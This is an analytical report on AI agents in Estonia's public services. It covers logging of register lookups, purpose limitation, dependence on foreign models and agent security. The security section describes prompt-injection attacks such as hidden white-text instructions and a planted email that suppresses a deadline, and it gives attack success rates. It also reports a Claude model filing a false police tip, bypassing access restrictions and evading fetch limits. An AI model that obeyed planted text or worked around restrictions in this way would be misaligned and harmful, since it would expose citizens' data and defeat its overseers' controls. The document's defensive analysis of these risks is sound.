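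Two public bodies objected to the design. Tervisekassa's *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026), a letter from the Health Insurance Fund, points out that the bill reverses current practice, in which the database that receives a query makes the entry. Under the bill, the body that sent the query would have to make it, because that body knows best which public task it was carrying out. The Fund would like to keep the present arrangement as an option. Otherwise the few bodies that have already joined voluntarily may have to rebuild their connections.

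Another reason to hesitate is that a body that looks at data improperly would write the official record of its own lookup, including the purpose. The July draft allows the database that released the data to add an entry, but doesn't require it, and forbids it if the body receiving the data has restricted the person's right to know. X-Road stores signed copies of each request at both ends, so RIA could at least compare the number of requests a database received with the number of entries the requesting bodies sent to the tracker. A gap would show that entries were missing, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a false purpose.

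*Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025), from the finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT), argues that the plan is too narrow and that the tracker should cover lookups by an agency's own officials as well as queries over X-Road. A welfare office's AI agent may do most of its work in the office's own database, and a tracker that covers only X-Road queries would miss all of that work.

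### How the Financial Intelligence Unit got bank statements

The best Estonian evidence on the uses and limits of logs comes from a case that didn't involve AI. For years, the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering and terrorist financing, obtained people's bank statements through the enforcement register. The register connects public bodies to banks, mainly so that the bodies can freeze accounts and collect debts. A statement reveals far more than a balance because it lists every payment to a pharmacy, a church or a divorce lawyer.

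The register replaced an older system called e-arest on 1 January 2024. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that every agency with access to the older systems automatically got access to the new one. Apparently nobody used the changeover to check which agencies had a right to which data. Public bodies then sent banks tens of thousands of inquiries in 14 months.

Ülle Madise, then the Chancellor of Justice, requested information from the justice ministry and from the centre that runs the state's registers. The Chancellor is an independent official who checks whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution. Madise concluded that agencies had been reading account holders' data without their knowledge or consent and without a proper legal basis. She thought parliament should decide, after proper analysis, whether an agency may see bank statements, and should write that decision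 explicitly into law.

Õiguskantsler (2024), the Chancellor's office, had already explained in a matter about bankruptcy that the law on banks requires anyone who sends a bank an inquiry to state its legal basis and what the data are for. However, even if a form has a box for the legal basis, an official can enter a law that doesn't support the request.

The finance ministry, Rahandusministeerium, disagreed with the Chancellor's reading. It maintained that the unit already had the right to demand statements, because they contain banking secrets and the law entitles the unit to banking secrets that it needs for its work. The argument had some merit, but the unit's power still rested heavily on inference, since no provision explicitly mentioned full statements.

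In the summer of 2025, Pakosta suspended the unit's access to the register. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) attributes the decision to an inspection, which was probably the Chancellor's own inquiry. The tax authority also lost its broader access and could use the register only for debt-collection orders.

LHV, a large Estonian bank, responded by claiming that the unit had unlawfully obtained its clients' statements 1,289 times between January 2020 and 18 July 2025. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports that the bank gave notice of a contractual penalty of €247.5 million. That is about €192,000 per lookup, so it is better read as a protest than as an estimate of harm.

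The suspension lasted more than a year. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called it a disproportionate response, and it did deprive investigators of a tool many people would want them to have. In late October 2026 parliament passed a law to restore access under conditions. The unit may request a statement only as far as a specific proceeding requires, and only if it can't get the information another way. It must log each request and document its legal basis and why it was necessary. The Data Protection Inspectorate will review the requests regularly.

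According to a summary of the bill by the Riigikogu, the parliament, people must also be told of a request for their statement after five years, once any legal ground for secrecy has ended. This applies only to requests made after the law takes effect, so the people subject to LHV's 1,289 lookups would not learn of them this way. At the end of October the law was awaiting the signature of the president, who by then was Madise. The unit declined to say whether the law fixed everything she had criticised as Chancellor.

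The requests came from a known agency through an official channel and passed the technical checks. Someone evidently recorded them, because the bank could count them afterwards. A signature proves who sent a request and a log proves that it was sent, but whether the agency was allowed to make the request depends on the law.

### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is a basic rule of the GDPR. An organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A public body that wants to use the data for a quite different purpose generally needs the person's consent or a law that allows it.

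A municipality that collects parents' addresses to allot kindergarten places may use them to write to parents about a place, but not to find out who keeps an unregistered dog, even if the same official handles both tasks. Ordinary access rights can't enforce this rule because they only control who may open the file, not how the data is used.

The enforcement register shows how such a rule gradually weakens. A channel for freezing accounts was already connected to the banks, so it was convenient to use it for reading statements too. Each new use required only a small technical change.

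Estonian law sometimes limits in advance how data may be used. Pääsuke, the state's system for mandates, shares a database with the records of people's consent to pass their data to companies. Sepp and colleagues stress that nobody may combine these sets of data, and that people may use each only for its own purpose. The bill would add another set, for companies' consent, under the same ban.

New uses of data don't always get such careful treatment. Imbi Jürgen, president of the Bar Association, complained on the website of the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry that a draft law amending the anti-money-laundering rules came with no data protection impact assessment and too little analysis of whether the intrusion was proportionate. She also said the draft completely ignored the EU's AI Act, but accepted that the planned processing might help prevent money laundering.

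Purpose limitation is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs, which always make the same queries. For an agent with the task "sort out this family's housing problem", almost any fact might help. The office therefore has to define a narrow purpose before the agent starts, such as checking whether the household's income is below the limit for rent support, and give the agent access only to the data needed for that purpose.

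### What a log entry for an agent should contain

When an AI agent makes a query over X-Road, the log entry has to contain more than it would for a person. An investigator can ask a person about anything the entry leaves out, but an agent may have been updated or replaced by then, and any explanation it gives afterwards may be made up.

This invented example shows what one could look like when a municipality's agent checks the income of a woman who has applied for help with her heating bill.

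| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 January 2027, 10:42:07 | When the agent asked |
| Person concerned | The applicant's personal code | Whose data it read |
| Software | Benefits agent, version 3.2 | Which agent asked |
| Acting for | The municipality's social department, with a named official in charge | For whom it asked |
| Authority | The department's permission to use the income service, and the version in force that day | Under which mandate |
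| Legal basis | The provision that lets municipalities check applicants' income | Why the lookup was lawful |
| Case and purpose | Heating support, application 118, income check | Why the agent needed the data |
| Data returned | Total income for October to December | What it learned |

For a personal agent, the software field would hold the agent code, and the authority field would point to the owner's mandate. The code alone wouldn't be enough, because several agents may share it.

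The office's case system, rather than the agent, should supply the case number, purpose and legal basis for each lookup, because a language model can produce a plausible purpose for any lookup, including one it made by mistake. The system should also refuse the lookup if there is no open case. An official can still open a case on a false pretext, but would have to do so deliberately and could be identified.

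A stated legal basis may also be wrong, as the bank case shows, but it is worth recording because it gives a reviewer something specific to check. If 1,289 entries cite the same provision, a lawyer needs to read that provision only once.

The log shouldn't repeat more of the data than necessary. An entry such as "Total income for October to December" shows a reviewer what the agent learned without copying the sum into another file. Even a bare entry can reveal something about a person, such as that a debt counsellor or a psychiatric clinic looked up their records, so offices have to protect the log much as they protect the records.

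Estonia's two pending bills are not yet consistent on personal data. The July draft on the tracker lists the personal data the tracker may process: names and personal codes. Sepp and colleagues explain that this list has to be in the law because the constitution requires a legal basis for limiting privacy. An agent code linked to a person would also be personal data, but it isn't on the list. When an office's agent makes a query by itself, there is also no person to name as the one who made it, and the citizen might see only the office. Both bills would amend the Public Information Act, so parliament could easily add the missing items.

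The draft also does not make clear who would record a lookup by a personal agent. It assigns this task to the public body that requested the data, or to the database when a company receives the data. An accountant's agent that reads a client's tax file may be neither a public body nor a company. The database should record the lookup in such cases, because the state cannot ensure that software on a private laptop reports its own lookups.

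### Thousands of lookups that nobody reads

Even the lower estimate of X-Road traffic comes to nearly nine requests a day for every person in Estonia, or more than 9,000 each over three years. Many requests don't concern an individual, so nobody's list in the tracker would be quite that long, but with 300 databases connected, some lists could run to thousands of lines. Hardly anyone will read them, and agents will make them longer.

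The office has the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent handles 2,000 heating applications in a winter and makes six lookups for each, it adds 12,000 entries to the log. An official who spent one minute on each entry would need 200 hours. In practice the office will open the log when someone complains, and people won't complain about a lookup they don't know about.

kl.lt's *Premjerė* reports that, after thieves took data from Lithuania's Centre of Registers, Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė has suggested automatically telling people when someone looks at their data. Notices would reach people who never open a tracker, but most people would soon switch them off if they got several a day. They would work better if sent only for unusual events, such as an agency reading a person's file for the first time or a lookup unrelated to any case the person knows about.

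If each entry included a case number, the tracker could also group the lookups by case, showing "heating support, six lookups" as a single line that expands on request. The applicant could then skip the line for her own application and would more easily notice one about a case she had never heard of.

Software can pause an agent that behaves unusually, such as one that normally needs six lookups per case and suddenly makes sixty, until an official has checked it. But a limit on volume would probably not have caught the Financial Intelligence Unit, whose lookups at LHV averaged about one every day and a half for more than five years. The whole practice lacked a clear legal basis, so no single lookup stood out from the rest.

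Someone therefore has to read a sample of the entries and check whether the law allowed each one. The sample can be small. If one entry in a hundred were improper, 300 chosen at random would very probably include at least one, as with the welfare office's test letters. The reviewers should come from outside the office, as the October law requires for bank statements, because officials are unlikely to question the way they have always worked.

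People could also have their own agents read the tracker and report anything strange. This would be a good use of a personal agent, though it would need a separate mandate. A list of every office that has accessed someone's data is sensitive, and that person may not want to send it to a foreign AI company.

### Inferring an illness from parking records

An agent's lookups can each be lawful and routine but together reveal something the person never told the office. In a town of 10,000 adults, for example, 20 might need dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure usually given in hospital three times a week. The municipality's agent has no access to health records. While handling a resident's request for a parking discount, it reads that he works part-time, parks beside the hospital every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning, and isn't employed there. Together, these facts suggest that he may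 be on dialysis.

The table shows how many people would still match after the agent adds each fact. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones.

| What the agent knows | Dialysis patients who match | Other residents who match | Chance that a match is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| He works part-time | 15 | 998 | 1.5% |
| He also parks by the hospital on those three mornings | 12 | 10 | 55% |
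| He also doesn't work there | 12 | 2 | 86% |

None of these facts is a secret by itself, and the last one only rules something out. Together they allow an agent with no other information about the man's health to infer with fair confidence that he has a serious illness. A language model's training data includes enough about hospitals for it to make the connection without an explicit calculation, and it may add to the file that the applicant "appears to be undergoing regular treatment".

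The log would contain an employment query and a parking query, both with a valid purpose. The health system's log would have no entry, because nobody opened a health record. If the man checked the tracker, he would see that the town had looked at his job and perhaps his parking, and would have no reason to worry.

European law covers such guesses. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian requirement to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that data count as sensitive if a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. By the same reasoning, a note about the man's probable treatment is health data. The municipality would need a legal ground for the note, and a parking discount is unlikely to provide one.

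The simplest protection is to give the agent less personal data. If a parking discount depends on income, the tax authority could confirm whether the applicant's income is above or below the limit without naming an employer or giving working hours. The parking system could confirm that the applicant has a permit without listing the mornings when it was used. Those two answers would let the agent complete the task without giving it details from which to infer anything else about the applicant.

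When a task needs detailed facts from several registers, the office should log both what the agent reads and what it concludes, and treat any new statement about a person as an entry that needs its own purpose and legal basis. The agent's remark about regular treatment would then appear in the man's tracker, where he could challenge it. The remark could be wrong, since he might be one of the two residents in the last row who don't have the illness and park there three mornings a week to visit someone.

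## Security when one agent can reach many databases

An agent that learns only whether a resident's income is below a limit can't guess at his illness or leak his employer's name or working hours. Agents with wider access go wrong in four main ways: someone plants instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent uses its access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them, a thief copies its keys, or the agent does something nobody wanted without an attacker's involvement.

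### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its task and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found a complete equivalent for language models. Developers can only train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources.

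Someone applying for rent support could upload a letter with an instruction for AI agents hidden in white type on a white page. An official reading the letter would not see the instruction, but the office's agent might treat it as part of its task and copy another tenant's details into its reply.

Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about this problem for years, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make such leaks possible. The agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A welfare office's agent that reads benefit records, opens people's letters and writes back meets all three.

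Taking away any one of them stops the leak but makes the agent less useful. The office saves less time if an official has to send every reply, and an agent that can't see the records can answer only general questions. An office could also split the work, so that one program reads the letter and passes on only a few fixed items, such as a date and an amount, to a separate agent that can query the registers. Planted instructions would then rarely reach the agent with the access. But details that don't fit the fixed items would be lost, such as the change of address mentioned by the woman who wrote about her missing cat.

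Strict technical rules help only if they have no gaps. Anthropic limits which web addresses its Claude chat assistant may open, to stop it from sending private information to an attacker's site. Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul found a loophole in this rule in July 2026.

### How often the attacks succeed

The best public figures come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government institutes that test AI and several large AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 AI models. The 41 scenarios included office and household tools, programming, and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Participants wrote text that the agent would come across, for example in an email or on a web page. In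 most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline.

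About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly safer on the whole. All these models date from 2025.

The competition made attacks easier by letting attackers see the conversation so far and know exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for a single message, not a forecast of real attacks. Real attackers have a different advantage, because they can buy a popular agent and practise on it at home for months. Practice helps, because successes in the competition kept rising in step with the number of attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

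Gray Swan has repeated the test with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a later three-week contest on agents as companies sell them. Newer models do considerably better. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 beat it a month later. According to the technology news site The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For rough comparison, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would be about 7% over 15 independent attempts.

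Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it operated a browser, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate for attacks of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic ran the scenarios in its own software, with its own safeguards around the model. A municipality that connects the same model to its benefit records would have to build and test its own safeguards.

TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* shows how an attack can still get through. The researcher asked the coding agent to summarise a web page, and the page led it through a series of small steps until he had control. Each step was defensible on its own, but nobody had approved the sequence. The agent was in a mode that lets it choose and run its tools without asking, which has been the default since mid-August.

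### Borrowed rights and stolen keys

An agent can also use its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case. A program that translated users' code had permission to write in a folder where the company also kept its billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the program's output, and the program overwrote the records.

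A welfare office's agent can make the same mistake because it serves every claimant and may therefore be allowed to read every claimant's file. Suppose a man writes in the chat window that he is helping his sister, and asks when her next payment will arrive. He hasn't hidden anything or broken into any system. If the agent tells him, it has let him use the office's access rights, and X-Road wouldn't detect this because it doesn't check who is behind a request.

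The remedy is to give the agent the same access rights as the person asking. Once the man has logged in with his eID, the agent should be able to open only his own file and those of people who have given him a mandate. This makes the service less convenient, since people have to log in before they can ask anything personal. If the sister is in hospital and unable to grant a mandate, an official has to deal with her brother.

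Someone who steals an agent's keys doesn't need to fool the agent, which was Cybernetica's worry about the draft law on agent codes. A stolen token is of little use if it expires after ten minutes, but a thief could still steal whatever the agent uses to obtain new ones. Limits on volume also help, because an agent that handles a hundred cases a day doesn't need to fetch ten thousand records in a night. If the limit is tight, however, accountants' agents will reach it every month on the day VAT returns are due.

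It is also safer if the AI model never sees a password, because planted text then can't make it reveal one. Anthropic's browser agent can work with a password manager that fills in the login itself. A hijacked agent can still act in the account once it is open, however. Anthropic therefore recommends running the agent in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. An Estonian who logs in to the tax portal and then lets the agent take over the session is going against this advice.

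### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a made-up tip in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

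Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip through a web form without any attacker being involved. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Submitting a tip is an obvious example on a page with a tip form. This assignment was badly chosen for a model with live internet access, and a browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the incident.

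Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, which Anthropic did not name. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

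Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Public services should expect this from personal agents. When a register denies Mari Tamm's building permit agent access to her neighbour's telephone number, a persistent agent may look for it somewhere less secure.

Detection was slow. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police hadn't known about it, but then found it in their records. The site had marked it as spam and not passed it on, which is the main reason the harm was small. The organisations affected by the incidents reported in July hadn't noticed anything either. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of those incidents,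 software that Claude had published during a test ran on 15 real systems, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The disclosure led the US administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (The Business Times, 2026). Cutting off the web protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like real use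 and easier for a model to recognise.

An Estonian form that requires an eID would have stopped an anonymous tip like this one, but not the same tip from an agent working in its owner's logged-in session. The police would then have a false statement under a real person's name.

### What each defence costs

None of the usual defences works against every kind of failure, and all of them take away some of what makes an agent useful.

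| Defence | Where it helps most | Where it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rights that expire soon | Limits the damage from any failure, and makes stolen tokens nearly worthless | Harmful actions within the rights | Someone has to define each job, and the agent stops when it needs more |
| Separating reading from acting | Planted instructions, and unintended actions such as the false tip | An agent that needs to do both, or reveals what it has read | Details that don't fit the fixed fields get lost |
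| Confirmation by the user | Payments, signatures and other rare, serious steps | Owners who approve everything | The owner's time, and work overnight |
| Rate limits | Mass copying with stolen keys | A single harmful action | Delays on busy days |
| Shut-off | An attack in progress | A failure nobody has noticed | Everyone who relies on the agent has to wait or use another route |

The competition showed that a hijacked agent can get around confirmation by describing a harmless action to its owner and carrying out a different one. The receiving system should therefore show the owner what it is about to do, on its own page or in the eID app, instead of relying on the agent's description. Tamm would then see "pay €490 to this account" from the tax authority.

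An agent with read access to twenty registers can expose a great deal of information without changing a single entry. Most public offices would do well to begin with narrow rights, because these limit what an agent can expose even when nobody understands what went wrong. Officials then have to decide in advance what each job needs, and users have to wait when a job turns out to need more.

### From a small failure rate to a yearly number

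Even a very reliable agent will fail often if a whole country uses it. Suppose agents one day carry out 7.4 million tasks a year, one for each visit to the state portal in 2025, and read text containing planted instructions in one task out of a thousand. Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so between 37 and 629 of these 7,400 attacks would succeed each year.

Suppose also that an agent does something seriously wrong without any attacker once in 100,000 tasks. With the lower attack rate, the yearly total is

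7,400,000 × (0.001 × 0.005 + 0.00001) = 111 incidents.

This is about two serious failures a week, even though the agents avoid them in 99.9985% of tasks. The share of attacked tasks and the rate of accidents are invented, and nobody has measured either for a public service. At this volume, having less than one serious failure a year would require a combined rate below one in 7.4 million tasks.

The table shows what happens if every incident exposes everything the agent can reach.

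| What the agent can reach | Incidents a year | Files exposed per incident | Files exposed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files of all 10,000 residents of a municipality | 111 | 10,000 | 1,110,000 |
| One official's 50 open cases | 111 | 50 | 5,550 |
| The case it is working on | 111 | 1 | 111 |

The harm from incidents depends on how much the agent can access, and falls by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom. The number of incidents stays the same, because planted text can manipulate the model regardless of what it is allowed to open.

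In practice, the number of incidents would also change a little. Criminals have less reason to attack an agent that can open only one file, but an office may need several narrow agents to replace a broad one, and each of them reads documents and can fail.

The calculation also misleadingly implies a steady two incidents a week. Estonia might instead go three years without a successful attack and then have a thousand in an afternoon. Dziemian and colleagues found attack methods that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. If most Estonian offices used the same model, a text that fooled one agent would probably fool the rest.

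### Estonia's own security failures

Estonia has already had a fault in a part that everyone uses, the chip in its ID cards. On 30 August 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned RIA about the chips, which were made by the German company Infineon and generated cryptographic keys in a partly predictable way. With enough computing power, someone could have worked out a card's secret key from its public one and then logged in or signed as its owner. About 750,000 cards had the flaw, more than one for every two inhabitants.

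The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September and suspended the affected certificates on 3 November, after preparing an update that people could install at home. Nobody found any sign that the flaw had been used. Shutting off the cards was clearly the right response, but it took 65 days because so much of the country depended on them. The country coped largely because Mobile-ID used different chips and kept working. An office that lets an agent take over a service needs a similar fallback, such as an ordinary web form and officials who still know how to process it. It would also need this fallback if it lost a foreign supplier for other reasons.

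In July 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded 286,438 identity photos from a state database through a shared service managed by RIA. He already had people's names and personal codes, and a flaw in how the service checked requests let him get their photos too. He sent the requests from thousands of internet addresses. RIA closed the service and the police arrested him within days.

The man could use other people's personal codes only because one service failed to check properly who was making the request. Even a perfectly secure database could have released the photos, because it trusted the service in front of it. An agent that can reach many registers would be in the same position as that service. Each request for a photo also looked ordinary, so a limit for each address would have achieved little. The database needed a limit on the total number of photos the service could fetch in an hour.

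Later leaks came from private companies. In 2023 intruders copied files on about 10,000 people from Asper Biogene, a genetic testing company in Tartu. In early 2024 someone took a backup copy of the Apotheka pharmacy chain's loyalty-card database, which contained nearly 700,000 personal codes and years of purchases. Police said the intruder had logged in with an administrator's account, so the credentials had been stolen.

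X-Road could not have prevented either leak, because the companies kept their own copies of the data. Both leaks included personal codes, which a thief could use to match someone's pharmacy purchases to other stolen files. Companies that run personal agents may build up similar collections, as their software reads tax files and medical appointments for thousands of customers. An operator that deletes each record once the job is finished leaves less for thieves to steal, but its agent will have to fetch the record again the next time it needs it.

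### What RIA and Cybernetica advise

Cybernetica studied the security of AI systems for RIA and finished in early 2024. Cybernetica says the work includes a risk analysis with possible countermeasures, an overview of the law, and a guide to the stages of introducing AI in a company. A worksheet helps companies identify how their system is set up and find the matching risks and remedies. For example, a company that sends customers' letters to someone else's model has to consider who else can read them, while one that runs the model on its own computers has to protect those computers.

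The guide was written for companies, but a small municipality could use the worksheet too. The guide dates from early 2024, when few organisations had software that could plan its own steps and query several databases. RIA's later principles for its Aruait project are more useful for agents. RIA also publishes a weekly summary of AI security news and an occasional longer analysis. A weekly summary can keep up with new attacks better than a guide can, but it helps only if someone in each office has time to read it.

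Dan Bogdanov, Cybernetica's chief scientific officer, wants organisations to treat security as both keeping strangers away from data and considering social effects such as discrimination. He chairs the cybersecurity commission of Teaduste akadeemia, the Estonian Academy of Sciences, which is compiling a catalogue of threats to the digital state. In *Eesti e-riigi riskide analüüs TA küberturvalisuse komisjonis*, Bogdanov explains that each entry describes the threat, what would have to happen first, who might attack, and the existing and other possible protections.

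In February 2026 the commission discussed a draft entry on a flaw or a deliberate backdoor in a software component of a state e-service. Its members weren't sure that offices apply the existing protections correctly. They learned that the state requires offices to consider security when they buy software, but has no data on whether they do. They also found little value in a common rule that caps purchases from high-risk countries at 10% of the total, because the author of even a small piece of code may be able to get into the whole system.

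That objection also applies to agents. An office might let an agent handle only 2% of its cases and consider the risk small, but if the agent has the same access as the officials who handle the rest, a successful attack on it could expose every file. At the same meeting, Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist on the commission, said that AI platforms would completely change how software is built and that Estonia would have to think quite differently about the security of its services. The commission decided to keep working on the draft.

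## Dependence on foreign AI models

The Estonian state controls its registers, X-Road and the ID card, but the AI model used to read a citizen's letter usually belongs to a foreign company. An office that rents a model doesn't receive a copy of it. Instead, the office sends the text to the supplier's computers, gets an answer back, and pays by the amount of text sent and received.

Registers grew out of records the state had to keep anyway, and a country of 1.4 million could afford the software to link them. But the strongest AI models need computing power and specialists that only a few companies can pay for. *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans, 2026) describes how the United States and China dominate key areas of advanced AI, cloud computing and chips. A small state that built its own model would therefore probably still train it on foreign hardware.

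It is hard to establish which models Estonian public services use now. The 2024 audit found that most large public bodies had used ChatGPT, but that doesn't show which model a particular service relies on. A public list of services and their suppliers would show how many services would stop if one supplier stopped. Hans, which has transcribed parliament's sittings since 2020, is one service with a local model. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) developed it, according to Kull's *AI research and the collaborative path to broad AI adoption* (2026).

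### Price, access, data and language

An office that rents a model depends on its supplier in four separate ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Price is the most visible form of this dependence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The previous version cost $10 and $50, so the price fell, but customers had no say in the change.

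Continued access to a foreign model depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Even a three-year fixed-price contract can't oblige an American company to disobey a US government order.

An office also has limited knowledge of what happens to the text it sends. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If a welfare office used the model, a foreign company could store a claimant's medical letter for a month. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company introduced new privacy safeguards for business customers in September. An office that completed its data protection assessment in June would have had to reread the terms three months later.

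Poor language quality is the slowest problem to fix. The Institute of the Estonian Language has found that cheaper models often write worse Estonian, and a foreign supplier has little commercial reason to improve it. A new version of a model could be worse at explaining a pension decision in Estonian even if it is better at programming, and an office would notice only if it tested the model in Estonian.

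### The shutdown of June 2026

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes' notice.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An Estonian office that used an older Claude model, or another company's model, would have seen no interruption.

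The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

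In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled, because the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and using a model over the internet may not count as an export. This uncertainty did not help customers in practice, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court case would have taken far longer.

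The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off from the models, and Brussels opened talks with Washington to regain access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). A small group of American cybersecurity firms regained Mythos 5 first, DW reports. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

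In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. An Estonian office should therefore assume that the restrictions could return. It should also ask whether the supplier's disclosures could include the office's own data.

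### The Tallinn debate and a hundredfold price rise

At the Tallinn Digital Summit in November, Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, asked what would happen if the AI that governments rely on cost a hundred times more. According to ComplexDiscovery, the panels that followed discussed alliances, regulation and the June shutdown.

At an earlier summit, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Prime Minister Kaja Kallas called for fewer dependencies on autocratic states, in a speech published by the Tallinn Digital Summit. By 2026 the worry had changed, and the summit's panels were discussing a shutdown ordered by Estonia's most important ally.

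To see what Pakosta's question would mean for a national assistant, suppose it handles 7.4 million tasks a year, one for each visit to the state portal in 2025, and uses Fable 5.2 for all of them. Suppose also, using invented token counts, that the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and official text and writes 500 to answer a short question, and reads 200,000 tokens over many steps and writes 10,000 to complete an application as an agent.

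| | Cost per task | Cost per year | Per year at 100 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | $0.06 | $444,000 | $44.4 million |
| Agent's task | $2.00 | $14.8 million | $1.48 billion |

The state could easily afford to answer short questions at today's price. At a hundred times that price, the answers would cost several times what Bürokratt had cost to develop by the time of the audit. The government would then probably switch to another supplier or go back to a simpler chatbot. The state could not sustain the last figure. Running Estonia costs about €21 billion, according to Daily Baltic's *AI may shift IT wealth toward heavy industry* (2026), and the agent would take about 6% of that at $1.15 to the euro.

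A hundredfold rise in the price per token seems unlikely while several companies compete and prices are falling. But the bill can also rise because each task uses more tokens. In this example, moving from short answers to agents makes the bill 33 times larger at the same price per token, so an office that budgets by the number of conversations could spend far more than it planned.

Some of that increase is avoidable. An agent rereads much of the same material at each step, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has already stored. If that rate applied to 80% of the input, the agent's yearly bill would fall from $14.8 million to about $5.6 million. A cheaper model could also handle the easy tasks.

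### Several suppliers

Contracts with two or three suppliers are the quickest protection against a price rise or a shutdown. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* argues that European governments should copy companies that already mix models, rather than treat dependence on American AI and a wholly European system as the only choices. After the June order, Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* advised organisations to plan for losing access to a model.

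The main burden of switching between models is testing. Two models given the same letter may generate requests for different documents or make errors on different sentences, so the office has to test both before it can switch safely, and again whenever either changes. That is a lot of work for a municipality with one IT specialist, but RIA could do much of it centrally.

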